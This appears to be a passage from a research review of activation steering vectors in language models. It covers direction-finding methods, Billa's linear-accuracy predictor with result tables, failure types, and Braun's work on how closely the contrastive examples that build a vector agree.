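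Later methods have also mainly found broad behaviours. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a second method by Mack and Turner, which trains a small network to imitate how several layers respond to an added vector. The method found hidden capabilities, changes of tone and ways around safety training.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, find directions without gradient search. They sample 30 answers to one prompt, average the activations over each answer, and take the two directions along which these averages vary most. Another language model then labels each direction after comparing texts generated with the direction added and subtracted. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched a quality that human annotators had said they would like to control. The same analysis applied to the texts instead of the activations gave 38.4%. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3%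 matched, because the strongest directions mostly reflected the structure of the answers.

This method seems poorly suited to precise tasks. If a prompt has one right answer and the model knows it, all 30 samples will be nearly identical, so there will be little variation to analyse. If the prompt is only "hot:", the samples may vary, but the directions would separate whatever continuations the model produced, and antonyms might not be among them.

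Researchers could find out how often a search misses a direction by running it on a task with a known vector. The antonym task in GPT-J would be a good test. If thousands of searches on prompts such as "hot:" never found a vector that produced antonyms for new words, a failed search on any other task would be very weak evidence that the task has no direction.

### Predicting success with the logit lens

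It would save a lot of searching if researchers could tell in advance where a vector will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a "linear accessibility profile" with three measurements at each layer:

- **Linear accuracy** is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first.
- **Probe gap** is how much accuracy improves when a small trained network adjusts the activation before the output layer reads it.
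- **Sensitivity** is how much a small random change to the activation alters the output.

Linear accuracy is the main predictor. Billa tested it on 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" for the continent of a country. The steering vector was the average activation for one answer minus the average for the other. Billa added it to prompts with the other answer and measured how much more likely the target became. These are some of the results in Gemma-2-2B:

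| Choice | Highest linear accuracy | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Singular or plural | 0.142 | 0.050 |
| Big or small | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Heavy or light | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Even or odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |

Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.86 to 0.91. It was this high partly because both values are near zero for some choices. Among choices with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but it was still 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of these figures is based on 9 to 14 choices.

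The profile also helped to choose a layer. Linear accuracy correlated with the effect of steering across layers, at 0.63 to 0.92 within five larger groups of prompts (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies). A trained classifier was far less useful, because it could distinguish the target answer from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the early layers, where steering had no effect.

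Billa explains the correlation by treating the output layer as roughly linear. If C stands for the output layer and d for the steering vector, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering works when C(d) gives the target word a high score. The choice between "even" and "odd" fits this account. Its linear accuracy was moderate, but C(d) ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above "odd", and steering did almost nothing.

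Billa also sorted the prompts on which steering failed, using measurements of each activation, and found four types of failure. Each type's share is a range across three groups of prompts.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activation looks like | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | It points away from the steering vector | The model lacks the knowledge |
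| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | It resembles the successful cases | The right word ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small changes have large effects | A nearby layer may work better |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Small changes have little effect, and the concept is weak | The model is not processing the prompt |

The interpretation of the most common type is doubtful. The steering vector separates one chosen answer from the others, so an activation could point away from the vector because it encodes a different, correct answer.

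These results carry over poorly to precise tasks, even though some of the prompts look like precise tasks. For prompts such as "The opposite of hot is", Billa's vector pushed the model towards the single answer "thin", whereas an antonym vector has to lead to a different answer for each word. Similarly, choosing between "singular" and "plural" means classifying a word, not forming its plural. Across Billa's five larger groups, which differ in format and number of answers, linear accuracy did not reliably predict which could be steered (correlation 0.18).

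The two kinds of vector also work in different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear accuracy stayed at zero for most of the network and rose only in about the last quarter. Using Billa's method, one would therefore choose a late layer. But Nadaf's best vector for capital cities in the same model worked at layer 4, long before the logit lens could decode the answer. The linear approximation suits a vector that favours one fixed word, because that vector needs little further processing. But a task vector depends on later layers to combine it with the query, and the approximation leaves out that step.

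Based on Nadaf's experiments, the best predictor so far of a direction's success on precise tasks is the model's accuracy when given examples, though this accuracy doesn't help in choosing which layer to use.

### Predicting success from agreement between examples

Another approach is to look at the examples that produce a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each pair of prompts had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. Braun subtracted the activation for the second answer from the activation for the first, then averaged these differences to get a steering vector.

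Two sets of examples can give the same vector even if the differences in one set agree much more closely than those in the other. If the differences are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.45 to it. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose differences agreed more closely. It was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector.

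Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Low agreement fits this explanation, but it could also come from badly matched pairs or a dataset that mixes several behaviours. Vectors made from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions yet performed about equally well, so a reliable vector need not be the only one that works.

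These measurements would be easy to repeat for precise tasks, using pairs of few-shot and zero-shot prompts for the same query. But high agreement wouldn't show what the vector triggers, just as it didn't for the faulty month vectors. One would therefore have to subtract the average over related tasks before measuring how well the remaining differences agree.
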